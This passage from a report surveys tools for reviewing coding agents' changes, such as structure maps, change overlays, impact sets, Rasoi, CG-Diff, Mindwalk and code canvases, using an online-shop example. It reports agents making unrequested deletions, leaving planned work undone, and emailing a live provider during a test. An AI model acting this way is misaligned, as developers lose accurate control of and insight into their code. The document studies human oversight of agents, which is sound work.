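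These results probably understate what current agents can do, since the study ran Claude Code with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model. The existing diagrams may also have been wrong. Sathvika and colleagues took them from a dataset in which 75% of diagrams had never changed, so a correct new diagram could lose marks for differing from an outdated one.

At the other extreme, Briechle, Chanchad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM-Assisted Architecture Recovery for Real-World ROS 2 Systems*, report almost perfect results for a robot that takes apart toy-brick constructions. Everything in their system-level diagram was correct, and it contained 95% of what was in a diagram drawn by hand. Their method first lists the robot's software components and the files that start them, then requires the LLM to build the diagram from those lists. But they tested only this one system, which had just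 ten components and about 1,500 lines of code.

The two studies set different tasks, because the robot's code already defines its components, while an LLM mapping an ordinary project has to decide what counts as a part. LLMs seem to do worst at this decision. The developers in De Luca and colleagues' study also rated sections close to the code more highly than the general overview. This supports having a program find the files and edges, and a person check any groups that an LLM proposes.

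### Moving between levels of detail

The C4 model, created by Simon Brown, divides a software system into four levels. De Luca and colleagues used the model to organise their documents, and Sahni and colleagues chose it because a tool can redraw the same levels after each edit and compare the results.

| Level | What it shows | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The system, its users and outside systems | The shop, its customers, the payment company and the email provider |
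| Containers | Applications and data stores that must be running | The web application and the database |
| Components | The main parts inside an application | Orders, Payments, Mail and Returns |
| Code | The files, classes and functions that implement a component | `place_order` and `send_confirmation` |

In 1996 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summarised a way to present large amounts of information as "overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The shop's developer could start with the components, zoom in on Returns and filter the map to show only what depends on `notify.py`. Selecting the remaining edge would open the import statement. Copernicus has another kind of filter, with which users can, for example, limit its tree to the interface code or arrange it by what users do.

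An overview also hides detail. If the old version of the map had grouped `notify.py` and the returns code as "Customer service", the edge between them would be inside that box and the overview would not show it. A tool should therefore mark a box when something inside it has a missing dependency, so that the developer knows to open it.

None of the four levels would show that the shop sends its confirmation email too early. The edges from Orders to Mail and Payments show that `place_order` uses both, but not which it uses first.

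### Keeping the map still

Many layout programs calculate positions from the edges, so a single new dependency can move much of the map. If Returns moves from the right side to the left, a reviewer has to find it again and may wonder whether the move means something. The map is easier to compare across versions if only the parts that changed look different.

This requires a stable identifier for each node, separate from its displayed name:

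```
{ "id": "returns", "name": "Returns",
  "files": ["returns/service.py"], "x": 620, "y": 240 }
```

If an LLM calls a part of the codebase "Returns" in one version and "Refund handling" in the next, a stable identifier shows that it is the same part. Without one, the software might report a deletion and an addition. Identifiers based on file paths have a similar problem when a developer moves a file, although software that detects renames can often match the old and new paths.

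With stored coordinates, software can update the map in four steps:

1. Match the old and new nodes by their identifiers.
2. Leave every matched node where it was.
3. Put each new node in free space near the nodes it connects to.
4. Keep the place of a deleted node empty, at least until the review is over.

The agent-written maps in *Rasoi* include identifiers and coordinates. Because the positions are fixed, edges cross and related parts end up far apart after many changes. The user can then ask for a new layout, preferably between reviews.

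A map can also be unstable because an LLM regroups the whole codebase each time. Copernicus creates new groups on each request, so a file could move to a different branch even though nobody has edited it. CodeBoarding can analyse only the files that changed, which should leave the other groups as they were. But software that updates a map this way must also recheck unchanged files that depend on the changed ones, such as `returns/service.py` in the shop.

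### Comparing the code with the structure a developer expects

A map of the current code doesn't show whether a dependency should be there. Software reflexion models, which Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan introduced in 1995, address this by starting with the developer's expectations. The developer lists the parts they expect and the dependencies between them, then writes rules that assign source files to those parts, such as "everything in `returns/` belongs to Returns". The software extracts the actual dependencies and compares them with the expected ones.

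If *H* is the set of expected dependencies and *S* is the set found in the source code, the result has three kinds of edges:

- agreements, which are in both: *H* ∩ *S*
- divergences, which are only in the code: *S* \ *H*
- absences, which the developer expected but the code lacks: *H* \ *S*

Suppose the shop's developer sees that `notify.py` has gone and assumes that the new mail code now sends the messages about returns.

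| Dependency | Expected? | In the code? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders → Payments | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Orders → Mail | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Mail → Settings | Yes | Yes | Agreement |
| Returns → Mail | Yes | No | Absence |
| Returns → `notify.py` | No | Yes | Divergence |

The last two rows point directly to the broken import. The comparison would show the absence even if the software had dropped the edge to the deleted file, because the developer had said Returns should use Mail. It doesn't help with the early email or the new retry rules, because they leave these dependencies unchanged.

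A divergence may also mean that the developer's expectation was wrong or out of date, so the developer has to decide whether to correct the expectation or the code. Writing down the expected structure takes time, but the developer can reuse it for later changes.

An LLM could produce a first draft. *Recovering Software Architecture Intent from Historical Work Items using Generative AI* (2026) describes an LLM that drew C4 diagrams from a project's past work items, which show what people planned to build. But where teams had organised their tasks by who would do them, the LLM presented those divisions as boundaries in the software. If a developer accepted such a draft unchecked, the resulting divergences would reflect the team's task list more than its code.

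### When the same agent makes the change and draws the map

Suppose the shop's agent deleted `notify.py` because it thought nothing used the file. If the same agent then draws the map, it will probably leave out the edge from Returns for the same reason. The developer may take the map as confirmation that the deletion was safe, although both come from the same misunderstanding.

The chance that the agent overlooks a dependency and the map also leaves it out is

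*P*(both miss it) = *P*(agent misses it) × *P*(map misses it, given that the agent did)

A fairly unreliable program that maps the codebase can be a better check than an accurate agent that repeats its own mistakes. As a hypothetical example, if the agent overlooks a dependency in 10% of changes and a separate program independently misses 10% of dependencies, both miss the dependency in 1% of changes. If the agent draws the map itself and repeats 90% of its oversights, the dependency is missing from both its reasoning and the map in 9% of changes.

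The most direct remedy is to have a separate program extract the edges from the code. If an LLM then names the groups, it should see the code but not the agent's account of the change, which could influence the names. Asking a different LLM to draw the whole map is weaker because it may overlook the same dependency.

Linking every node and edge to the source code lets a reviewer catch parts of the map that aren't in the code, but it doesn't reveal parts the map omits. Links also don't work everywhere a map is shown. CodeBoarding's maps in pull requests, for example, have no clickable nodes because GitHub doesn't support them in this type of diagram.

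A validator, a program that checks the map before anyone sees it, can look for omissions too. How much it catches depends on its rules. Many diagram tools check only that the text describing a diagram follows the notation. That is worth doing, as *Code2UML* (2026) found that its agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, often broke the notation in system context diagrams. But valid notation says little about accuracy. Claude Code produced a drawable diagram for 324 of Sathvika and colleagues' 340 projects, and nearly all of those in the hand-checked sample were inaccurate. A stricter validator would require that:

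- every file on the map exists
- every edge cites a line that contains the import, call or other dependency
- every source file belongs to a node or is on a list of deliberate exclusions
- every dependency that static analysis finds between two parts is on the map

The last rule would catch the missing edge from Returns to `notify.py`, as long as the analysis keeps imports that no longer lead anywhere.

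Running the program can also reveal dynamic calls that static analysis misses. But this captures only what happens during the run, so a map based on the shop's tests alone would leave out the edge the developer needs.

CGRizz uses LLM agents to propose why a Java analysis tool missed a call, and accepts an explanation only if three checks agree. The first monitors the original program as it runs, the second reproduces the missed call in a small test program, and the third adds a warning to the analysis tool and confirms that the warning appears. LLM agents write all three checks, but the results come from running real software. Rafieian and colleagues then manually examined the 151 explanations that passed, and all were correct.

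## Marking an agent's changes on the structure map

A change overlay marks which parts and dependencies on a structure map an agent plans to change or has changed. To mark finished edits, software compares maps of the codebase from before and after the agent's run.

### Comparing two versions of a map

The comparison has four steps:

1. Map the old and new versions of the code with the same method.
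2. Match the nodes that have the same identifier, such as a file path.
3. Mark a node as added if it is only on the new map, and as removed if it is only on the old one. If it is on both, compare its contents and mark it as modified or unchanged.
4. Sort the edges in the same way, identifying each by the two nodes it connects and the kind of dependency.

In the online shop, the old map has six files and the new one has seven. The overlay marks two nodes as added (`mail/sender.py` and `mail/templates.py`), one as removed (`notify.py`) and three as modified (`orders/service.py`, `payments/client.py` and `config.py`). The other two, `returns/service.py` and `tests/test_orders.py`, are unchanged.

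| Dependency | Old map | New map | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders/service.py` → `payments/client.py` | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| `payments/client.py` → `config.py` | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| `tests/test_orders.py` → `orders/service.py` | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| `returns/service.py` → `notify.py` | Yes | Leads to a missing file | Broken |
| `orders/service.py` → `mail/sender.py` | No | Yes | Added |
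| `mail/sender.py` → `mail/templates.py` | No | Yes | Added |
| `mail/sender.py` → `config.py` | No | Yes | Added |

Marking the edge to `notify.py` as broken distinguishes it from an edge that disappears because the agent deliberately removed the import from the returns code. A simpler comparison might mark both as removed. Software can tell them apart by checking whether the file where the edge starts has changed. The import is a line in `returns/service.py`, so if that file is unchanged, the import is still there and the agent has probably deleted, moved or renamed its target. The mark leads the developer to the silent defect, in a file that the diff omits.

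The marks don't show that the confirmation email goes out before the payment, because edges don't indicate the order of calls. The overlay draws attention to `payments/client.py`, but the developer has to open the diff to learn that the retry rules are different.

The missing test appears only as an unmarked node, which is easy to overlook. It would be easier to notice if the overlay also showed the plan, with an outline around every planned file and a fill colour on every edited one. `tests/test_orders.py`, which was planned but not edited, would then have only an outline, and `payments/client.py`, which was edited but wasn't in the plan, would have only a fill.

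The marks are only as reliable as the two maps. *How Visualization Helps Unblock the AI Coding Bottleneck*, an article on the investor Heavybit's website, describes this problem in Noodles, an open-source diagram tool. Its makers first had an LLM draw the diagrams, but the output was different every time. They switched to parsing the code for functions and calls, and kept the LLM for grouping and describing the results.

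Suppose an LLM redraws a map of 60 parts, and each part has a 5% chance of getting a different identifier for no good reason. About three parts would then look as if the agent had replaced them. A reviewer who investigates a few of these false marks may start to ignore the real ones.

### Impact sets

Once reviewers know what changed, they also need to know what else the change could affect. Gasparini, Fregnan and colleagues, in *CHANGEVIZ*, name this as one of the two main challenges of code review, along with understanding the change itself. An impact set is the set of files that a change could affect. Software finds it by following dependencies backwards:

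1. Start with the changed files.
2. Add every file that depends directly on one of them.
3. Add the files that depend on those, and continue until no new files turn up.

This needs the edges from both maps, because the dependents of a deleted file may appear only on the old one. In the shop, each changed file has these dependents:

| Changed file | Files that depend on it, directly or indirectly |
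|---|---|
| `notify.py` | `returns/service.py` |
| `orders/service.py` | `tests/test_orders.py` |
| `payments/client.py` | `orders/service.py`, `tests/test_orders.py` |
| `mail/sender.py` | `orders/service.py`, `tests/test_orders.py` |
| `mail/templates.py` | `mail/sender.py`, `orders/service.py`, `tests/test_orders.py` |
| `config.py` | `payments/client.py`, `mail/sender.py`, `orders/service.py`, `tests/test_orders.py` |

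The changed files and their dependents together make up all eight files. The impact set contains `returns/service.py`, but it is useless as a guide because the developer would still have to check every file.

Impact sets can grow quickly in larger codebases too. If every file had three dependents, with no overlap, tracing back four steps would reach 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 files. Dependents usually overlap, which slows the growth, but a change to a settings file or a shared library can still affect most of a program.

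Following dependencies between functions instead of files gives smaller sets. If the agent only added an email setting to `config.py`, the payment code is left out because it doesn't read that setting. Another option is to follow dependencies for only one step, which is roughly how ChangeViz, by Gasparini and colleagues, works. *CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) describes ChangeViz as adding two bars to GitHub's page, one showing where a function is defined and the other showing where it is called.

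The kind of change also matters, because code that uses a deleted file will nearly always fail when it runs, while code that uses an edited file may still work. Listing only the direct dependents of deleted files would reduce the shop's set to `returns/service.py`, the file the developer needs to see. But it would also hide anything the new retry rules might break, so it is better to put these dependents at the top of a longer list than to show them alone.

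An impact set can't include a dependency that is missing from the map. *Dependency visualization for code review*, by Watkins, presents a report from the company Softagram that partly makes up for this. The report shows a change's new, removed and changed dependencies, and uses the project's history to find files that developers have tended to change together. That history might suggest a connection that a parser misses, but it is weaker evidence than an import because developers also change unrelated files together.

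### How Rasoi makes an overlay

*Rasoi* applies this kind of comparison to coding agents' work. Sahni and colleagues built it as a design probe, a working prototype for studying how people would use such a tool. They first talked to eight developers who regularly used agents. These developers found it hard to notice unexpected changes elsewhere in a system, trace bugs an agent had introduced, and tell whether a codebase still worked the way they thought it did after repeated edits.

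To set up Rasoi, a developer copies rules into the coding agent's instructions. The rules tell the agent how to write a snapshot, a file that describes the codebase at the levels of the C4 model. The snapshot lists the main thing users do with the system, the outside services, the applications and their components, and the flows of data and requests between them. A validator checks the file, and Rasoi compares it with the previous snapshot.

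The main screen first shows the system and the outside services it uses. A summary counts the nodes and edges that the agent added, modified or removed, and colours mark them on the map. Pointing at a node shows a short description and highlights its immediate neighbours. The developer can zoom in on a component while a small map in the corner shows where it belongs. The developer can also animate the edges to show which way data flows.

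The paper illustrates this with a request much like the shop's. A developer asks the agent to add a confirmation email for each catering request submitted, then uses the overlay to check whether the agent has also changed unrelated parts, such as payments or login.

Rasoi stores every snapshot in a session, so developers can go back to earlier ones. What the overlay shows depends on which old version the developer chooses. If an agent removes a feature on Monday and the developer compares only two snapshots from Tuesday, the overlay doesn't mark the removal.

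Because the agent writes the snapshots, they can repeat its mistakes about the code. Rasoi also limits the map to primary modules and explicit relationships to keep it readable. If the agent considered the shop's `notify.py` too minor for either snapshot, the map would not show the file's deletion.

### Seven days with 12 developers

Sahni and colleagues installed Rasoi on the computers of 12 people who regularly used coding agents. Nine were students, most of them doctoral students in computer science, and three were engineers. The participants used it for seven days on their existing projects, including an Android app, a robotics simulator and a plasma-physics program. The researchers asked about their experience each day, interviewed them at the end, gave them a survey and collected their maps.

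The case that best supports the overlay involved an Android accessibility service. Its developer had asked the agent to make the system "more robust" and was surprised when the summary showed a removal they hadn't requested. The agent had deleted a short audio cue that warned users. The program could run without the cue, and someone testing the new robustness features might not notice it was missing. A diff would also have shown the deletion, but among all the other edits.

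Another developer asked an agent to split the code of a portfolio website into cleaner modules. Rasoi showed no new or deleted nodes, even at the most detailed level, which made the developer suspicious before running the code. According to the paper's main text, the restructuring had broken the program, but a caption suggests that the agent had probably never carried it out. The overlay probably helped less here than in the audio case, because the developer discovered the failure as soon as they ran the program.

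Both developers had clear expectations, and the overlay showed that the agent's changes didn't match them. One expected no removals, and the other expected new modules. The same marks would be much less useful to someone who asks an agent to "improve the app" without knowing which parts that involves.

The overlay also helped explain a problem one participant already had. They were extending a program that trains and evaluates a machine-learning model, and training seemed to run but the evaluation results hardly improved. Rasoi helped them see that the agent hadn't updated the scripts that load and evaluate the model. Similarly, the fault in the shop's returns code is in a file that the agent should have changed.

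More often, participants used Rasoi to confirm that a change had stayed within scope. One checked that an agent adding a feature to a command-line tool had edited only the code that handles commands. The developer of the Android service said of another refactoring that the flow "still held together" and that seeing the modified files "gained my trust". The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because an overlay can show that the expected parts are still connected but not that they still work.

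The survey used a seven-point scale, and Sahni and colleagues counted answers from 5 to 7 as agreement:

| Statement about Rasoi | Participants who agreed (of 12) |
|---|---|
| It helped them understand how parts of the codebase were connected | 11 |
| It helped them understand how a change fitted into the larger system | 11 |
| They could move smoothly between overviews and details | 10 |
| It made them more confident in their own understanding | 10 |
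| It was most useful at specific moments | 8 |
| It increased their trust in the coding agent | 2 |

Sahni and colleagues see the gap between 10 and 2 as a good sign, since such a tool is meant to help developers judge changes for themselves. But participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were almost as confident when they missed a defect, so the rating is weak evidence of how well Rasoi's users reviewed their agents' work.

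The study had no comparison group. Participants might have learned as much from a list of changed files or an unmarked diagram, and Sahni and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these effects. They also didn't measure what share of problems participants noticed, which would have required knowing about the problems participants missed. The removed audio cue may have been one of two unwanted structural changes that week, or one of 20.

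Most participants valued Rasoi at specific moments, turning to it after a refactoring, a failed attempt at debugging or a series of changes that had left them unsure about the state of the code. This suggests offering an overlay when the agent finishes a substantial change, instead of keeping one on the screen throughout. Doing so would also avoid writing a snapshot after every small edit.

Some participants wanted details that the C4 levels didn't provide. One was moving an app from Firebase to Supabase, another database service, and needed to know which functions still used Firebase. The plasma physicist wanted to trace how a change to the mesh, the grid on which the program does its calculations, would affect the magnetic field. This amounts to asking for an impact set. For both questions, a filter that follows one dependency would probably have been more useful than extra nodes on the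 map, which might not have answered either.

### Graph and city views in code review

Researchers had drawn code changes as graphs before coding agents became common. *Graph-based visualization of merge requests for code review* (Fregnan, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2023) presented ReviewVis, which adds a graph to merge requests, GitLab's name for pull requests. The graph's nodes are the classes and methods in the change. According to *Visual Integration of Static and Dynamic Software Analysis in Code Reviews* (Krause-Glau, Damerau and colleagues, 2024), ReviewVis parses the old and new code into syntax trees and compares them to decide which files to mark as added, deleted or changed. Reviewers can go from a node to its code.

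Nine professional developers at one company tried ReviewVis, and 37 people answered an online survey about it. A second survey, with 31 participants, asked specifically about understanding changes. The developers thought ReviewVis helped them understand and navigate changes, but these studies collected opinions, so they don't show that people found more defects.

Krause-Glau and colleagues also report that ReviewVis offered little help with small merge requests and needed improvement for large ones. This is a problem for reviewing agents' work if reviewers most need help with large changes. In the shop, a graph of only the changed code would also leave out the returns code.

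ExplorViz, the tool that Krause-Glau and colleagues extended for code review, draws a program as a city. Packages (groups of classes) are districts, and classes are buildings. A building's height shows how many objects of its class exist while the program runs, and pipes between buildings represent calls. ExplorViz marks changes with textures, such as plus signs on anything new, because colours already have other meanings.

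Unlike the other tools in this section, ExplorViz combines the code's structure with a record of the program running. When somebody opens or updates a pull request, one automatic job analyses the Java code and another runs the program while a script imitates users. The tool then updates the pull request's description with a link to the city. A reviewer can compare two versions of the code, along with a ten-second recording of what each one did.

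The recordings cover only what the script triggers. For the shop, a script that processed a return would make the broken import fail. The recordings would help less with the early email, because each one combines ten seconds of activity and so doesn't show whether an order called the email code before the payment code.

Krause-Glau and colleagues demonstrated the city on PlantUML, a program in which they found more than 2,400 classes. Changes were hard to see when everything was displayed, even with the textures, so they added buttons that hide the recordings or show only the differences. Switching between versions of such a large program was also slow. They describe the tool as work in progress and report no test of whether it helps reviewers.

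CG-Diff, by Gyawali and colleagues, rearranges the diff itself to follow calls between changed functions, instead of putting a graph beside it. It finds entry points, which are changed functions that no other changed function calls. Under each one, it lists the changed functions that the entry point calls, then the functions those call, and so on.

If the shop's new retry rules are inside the `charge` function, the tree would have `place_order` as an entry point, with `send_confirmation` and then `charge` below it. This would show that the email comes before the payment, which no mark on a structure map shows. The diff also shows this order, but the reviewer has to find the two calls among the surrounding lines.

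How well this works depends on how closely the changed functions are connected. Gyawali and colleagues examined 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects and measured the share of changed functions that called, or were called by, another changed function. The median share was 30%, and in about 40% of pull requests it was at least half. They then looked more closely at 15 well-connected pull requests and judged that a reviewer needed to read 110 of the called functions to understand their callers. Of those, 58 were in a different file from the caller, so a file-by-file diff would have separated the two.

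Seven developers then reviewed one unfamiliar pull request on GitHub and another in CG-Diff. They found it easier to get an overview in CG-Diff and could click through to related functions, while on GitHub they often had to search, and one gave up looking for a definition. But when they later summarised the changes and suggested how to split them up, the results were similar for both tools. The researchers told participants that finding defects wasn't the goal, so the study supports using CG-Diff to move around a change but doesn't test whether it helps reviewers catch errors.

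CG-Diff can also confuse people. It shows a function more than once when several entry points lead to it, and one participant mistook this for duplicated code. The tool attaches changes outside functions, such as imports and settings, to a function that uses them, and another participant felt that some changes were missing. It is worrying if someone reviewing an agent's work loses track of these changes, because a single changed setting can alter how a whole program behaves.

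### Replaying an agent's session on a map

Comparing two versions doesn't show what the agent did in between, such as which files it read before editing. Some tools recover this from the session log, the agent's record of its actions. One is Mindwalk, which SourcePulse's *mindwalk* page describes as a tool for Claude Code and Codex. It lays out the project's files in fixed positions and colours each by whether the agent came across it in a search, read it, edited it or never visited it. The glow around a file shows how often and how deeply the agent worked on it.

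Users can play back the session, jump to a particular request, or pin a file to see its history. Mindwalk also marks edits that the agent made after its last check. This is useful because tests that passed before an edit don't show whether the edit works. *Wake*, a similar tool for Codex, labels files that the agent modified without reading.

Reading marks are more informative when shown with dependencies. A tool could look for files that depend on changed code but were never opened by the agent. If the shop's agent had read `tests/test_orders.py` but not `returns/service.py`, this search would narrow the impact set to `returns/service.py`, the one unchanged file with a defect. A mark showing that the agent did read a file is less reassuring, since an agent can read a file and still overlook an import.

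Programmers who discussed Mindwalk online disagreed about whether it is worth using. One objected that scanning a text diff is quicker than watching an agent travel through a 3D map. Another replied that in a large codebase, a picture shows sooner whether the changes are in the right areas, such as the interface or the database. The objection is strong against watching a whole replay, but a still picture of the final state shows where the changes are without any playback. Mindwalk's maker built it mainly to compare how different LLMs explore a codebase, and the agent's route matters more for that than for deciding whether to accept a change.

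A map of files also can't show actions outside the repository. Suppose the shop's agent tested the new feature by sending a confirmation through the live email provider. A real customer might receive it, but no file would change and nothing on the map would be highlighted. Wake records commands and web activity in its list of events, and *Mind Map*, a documentation page for another session viewer, describes a graph in which web requests and commands have their own nodes. The developer could see from such a node that the agent had contacted the email provider, but would still have to check the provider's own records to find out who received the message.

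## Arranging code on an infinite canvas

An infinite canvas is an unbounded, zoomable surface on which a developer can place files, functions and notes side by side. The online shop's developer can use one to read `orders/service.py` alongside the mail and payment code it uses, with arrows from each call to the function it refers to. A structure map shows only that `orders/service.py` uses that code.

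### What a canvas adds to a map

The canvas mainly adds the ability to read code from several files at once. In most editors, each file fills a tab, so comparing functions from two files means remembering one while looking at the other. Developers can split the window into panes, but *Code Bubbles* (Bragdon, Zeleznik and colleagues, 2010) found in a small pilot that this was difficult with more than a few functions.

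Users can also choose where code goes on the canvas. The shop's developer could put the payment code next to the order code, even though they are in different folders. According to Microsoft Research's *Code Canvas* page, its canvas is meant to use spatial memory, people's memory for where things are, to keep developers oriented. Users can add notes too, such as "should this wait for the charge?" next to the line that sends the email.

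With semantic zoom, zooming out changes what the canvas shows instead of just shrinking it. GitMaps, an open-source canvas for code, shows whole files close up, only their names at medium distance, and a miniature map from far away. At medium distance, the shop's developer would see the name `orders/service.py` but not the misplaced email call inside the file.

### Opening, connecting and placing code

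In Code Bubbles, a prototype Java editor from Brown University, the developer types part of a function's name into a search box, and the function opens on the canvas in a frame called a bubble. If the developer then opens a function that this code calls, the editor puts it in a new bubble alongside and draws an arrow from the call.

A bubble starts out at most 55 characters wide and 40 lines tall. The software wraps longer lines and collapses blocks of code in longer functions. Some of the 14 professional developers who tried an early version said this might make them overlook important code, though they didn't expect it to be a serious problem. It would be more serious in a review, where a collapsed block might contain the agent's edit, so a review tool should keep every changed line visible.

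When a new bubble overlaps others, the software pushes them aside. It compares possible arrangements by the total distance the bubbles would have to move:

*total movement* = Σ √((*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ)² + (*y*ᵢ′ − *y*ᵢ)²)

Here (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) is the old position of bubble *i*, and (*x*ᵢ′, *y*ᵢ′) is its new one. Suppose the software can make room by pushing one bubble 300 pixels to the right or two bubbles 100 pixels down. The second option moves bubbles 200 pixels in total, so the software chooses it. The search lasts at most 0.4 seconds, and the software uses the best arrangement found. This keeps most of the code near where the developer left it.

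The same team described a fuller version in a second paper, *Rethinking the User Interface Paradigm of Integrated Development Environments* (Bragdon, Reiss and colleagues, 2010). Developers can add notes and flags, and name groups of bubbles. They can also save an arrangement and email it to a colleague, who can open it in their own copy of the program. Someone who had worked out how the shop's order and payment code interact could prepare this view for another reviewer.

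### Three designs from around 2010

While the Brown team was developing Code Bubbles, Microsoft was working on Code Canvas. DeLine and Rowan, in *Code Canvas*, wanted to replace the separate compartments of an ordinary editor with one surface that holds all of a project's documents. The two teams later worked together on Debugger Canvas, an extension to Microsoft's editor Visual Studio. Microsoft's *Code Canvas vs. Code Bubbles vs. Debugger Canvas*, a post by one of the developers, compares the three:

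| | Code Canvas | Code Bubbles | Debugger Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The whole project | Code and other material for the current task | The functions that run during a debugging session |
| What determines position | Each item's place in a diagram of the software | Whatever suits the task | The order in which functions run |
| Can the same code appear twice? | No | Yes | If the user wants |
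| How long it lasts | Permanently, shared by a team | Usually for one task | For one debugging session |

Code Canvas suits spatial memory best because each item has only one location. Code Bubbles saves space by leaving out irrelevant code, but the reviewer has to know which code is relevant.

A version of Debugger Canvas for Python could show directly that the shop sends its confirmation email before charging the card. If the developer stepped through an order with a declined card, the bubble for `send_confirmation` would open before the one for `payments.charge`. The developer would still have to think of trying a declined card.

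Microsoft released Debugger Canvas in June 2011. *Debugger Canvas* (DeLine, Bragdon and colleagues, 2012) reports more than 14,000 downloads of the tool and concludes that a canvas works best as a mode that people switch to inside their usual editor. The canvas helped most with long or complicated sequences of calls and with large or unfamiliar codebases.

Ten people tried the tool in the lab before its release. That version created a new canvas for every debugging session, which was the most important usability problem because people debugged in many short sessions. A developer who repeatedly asks an agent for corrections also works in short rounds, so a review tool should probably keep the same canvas until the developer accepts the change.

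### Whether people find code faster

*Effectiveness of Spatial Overviews for Navigating Software Projects* (Morrice, Gutwin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a fixed layout helps people find files. Its tool, Thumbview, shows a miniature of every file in a project, arranged in columns. Clicking on a miniature opens the file at that point. The software sets the positions, so users don't arrange anything. To read code in the overview, they have to hold down a key to enlarge it.

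In the first of two studies, 24 current and former students looked for files in an unfamiliar real project with 75 Python files. Each person used both Thumbview and an imitation of a standard editor with a search bar and a folder list. They returned to the same files several times, so they could learn where those files were.

| Task | Average time with the standard editor | Average time with Thumbview |
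|---|---|---|
| Find a file by name | 4.94 s | 3.55 s |
| Find the file directly above or below a named one | 5.86 s | 4.38 s |
| Switch between two sets of five files | 5.65 s | 4.96 s |

The advantage grew as people returned to the same files. They used search in 64% of attempts with the standard editor but in about a third with Thumbview. One participant said they searched for a new file once or twice and then remembered roughly where it was. This is good evidence that people can use spatial memory to find code files, at least on the 27-inch screen in the study.

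Thumbview saved the least time in the task that most resembles a review, in which people moved among several files and had tabs and a list of recent files. It saved 0.69 seconds per file. At that rate, a reviewer who switched files 60 times would save about 41 seconds.

Morrice and colleagues think Thumbview works best for projects with fewer than about 200 files, because with more files the miniatures would become very small. Of the 1,000 most-copied projects on GitHub, half had fewer than 250 files.

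### Whether people understand code better

Seeing functions side by side may help more than finding them quickly. Bragdon and colleagues gave 20 students two bugs to fix in a drawing program with 280 functions. Some used Code Bubbles, and the others used Eclipse, an ordinary editor they already knew. Each bug required changing only one line, and the students had up to 45 minutes per bug.

Students with Code Bubbles took 33.2% less time over the two tasks and fixed more of the bugs. The difference was clear for one bug but could have been due to chance for the other.

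Code Bubbles users spent an average of 3.5 minutes navigating, compared with 11.6 for Eclipse users. This difference accounts for only 8.1 of the 24 minutes saved. Bragdon and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining saving came from having less to remember, since Code Bubbles users had an average of 11 functions fully visible near the end of a task. Eclipse users flipped rapidly between the same two functions an average of 9.2 times, and four of them pasted functions next to each other as comments to compare them.

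That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately. The groups used different programs, so other features of Code Bubbles may have contributed, though not zooming or grouping, which the researchers had switched off.

The experiment is also very different from reviewing an agent's change. Before the students started, the researchers demonstrated each bug and told them where to begin reading, but the shop's developer doesn't know that anything is wrong. Seeing the order and payment code together may help explain why a customer with a declined card received an email, but the developer has to suspect a problem first.

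Professional developers expected a canvas to help with reviews. Bragdon, Reiss and colleagues had 23 of them try Code Bubbles for about an hour and a half. They rated it 4.04 out of 5 for reviewing code, where 5 meant "much easier" than in their usual editor. Five of the developers suggested using it for code reviews. But their tasks involved comparing, understanding and debugging code, and nobody had to accept or reject a change.

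These studies therefore support using canvases to find and understand code. They don't show whether reviewers using a canvas catch more of an agent's mistakes, because no participant in the experiments by Bragdon, Morrice and their colleagues was asked to review an agent's work.

### Haystack and GitMaps

Haystack, launched in 2024, was a code editor built around a canvas. In *Haystack Editor*, its founders, Subramaniam and Yatvitskiy, described a codebase as a graph of functions and classes that users could explore and edit. After a user made changes, an AI assistant predicted what else needed to change and showed its proposed edits on the canvas for the user to accept or dismiss. If the shop's developer had deleted `notify.py` by hand, a good prediction would have been an update to `returns/service.py`.

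Haystack drew connections as users moved from one piece of code to another. In *Launch HN*, the founders' announcement on the forum Hacker News, a user asked about links between services that call each other over a network. Subramaniam replied that users would probably have to draw these links themselves, or that AI would have to work them out.

Another user thought that moving around a canvas with even half a dozen files open would be tedious. Subramaniam usually kept the relevant code on the screen and jumped around with keyboard shortcuts. This suggests that much of the canvas's value comes from the part that fits on the screen.

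A third user warned that a simple row of code panels had done better than a canvas in some early user studies. The comment gives no details, but a row is worth testing. It would still let the shop's developer read `place_order` beside `charge`, and it would take less arranging than a canvas.

GitMaps is aimed more directly at reviewing agents' work. It puts all the files in a repository on a canvas, where users can drag them into groups that stay in place between sessions. Users can also make layers, which are separate arrangements of the same files for different concerns, such as logging in or storing data. Pressing an arrow key moves to another commit and shows its diff inside each file, without changing the layout.

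GitMaps' maker had been building infinite-canvas editors for about three years and finished this one after working with coding agents, which "touch dozens of files per session". The maker writes that reviewing those files one tab at a time didn't work and that laying them out on a canvas made the review manageable, but this is one person's experience with their own tool.

GitMaps can display large projects such as React, a 6,800-file library for building web pages, but no reviewer can read that many files. A useful canvas for review has to bring the changed files together with the files that depend on them. According to its README, GitMaps lets users draw links between lines of code and display a dependency graph. The README lists comments as a future feature, so reviewers may have to keep their notes elsewhere.

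### Reviewing the shop's change on a canvas

The shop's developer starts with `place_order`, then opens the two functions it calls around the new line. The canvas might look like this, with plus signs marking the agent's additions:

```
place_order (orders/service.py)
    reserve_stock(order)
+   send_confirmation(order)  ---------->  send_confirmation (mail/sender.py)

+       deliver(order.customer, message)

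    charge = payments.charge(order)  --->  charge (payments/client.py)
    order.mark_paid(charge)                    if response.declined:

raise CardDeclined
```

The arrow to the email code leaves `place_order` above the arrow to the payment code, so the developer can see that the email is sent before the card is charged. The payment code, shown alongside, stops with an error in `charge` if the card is declined, but the email has already gone out by then.

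A diff also shows the email call above the payment call. But the lines that handle a declined card haven't changed, so the diff of `payments/client.py` may leave them out. The canvas shows the whole function, which makes the consequence of the wrong order easier to see.

This works only if the developer opens both functions. Someone who reads the new email code, finds it correct and stops has learned nothing about payments. A tool could reduce this risk by opening every changed function, along with the functions called immediately before and after an added line. That would fill the screen if the change affected dozens of functions.

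The broken import in `returns/service.py` is harder to find this way. A canvas that shows every file includes the returns code, but it looks like any other unchanged file, and a canvas that shows only what the developer opens leaves it out. The developer could bring it up by opening the old version of `notify.py` and listing everything that refers to it, but has to think of doing so.

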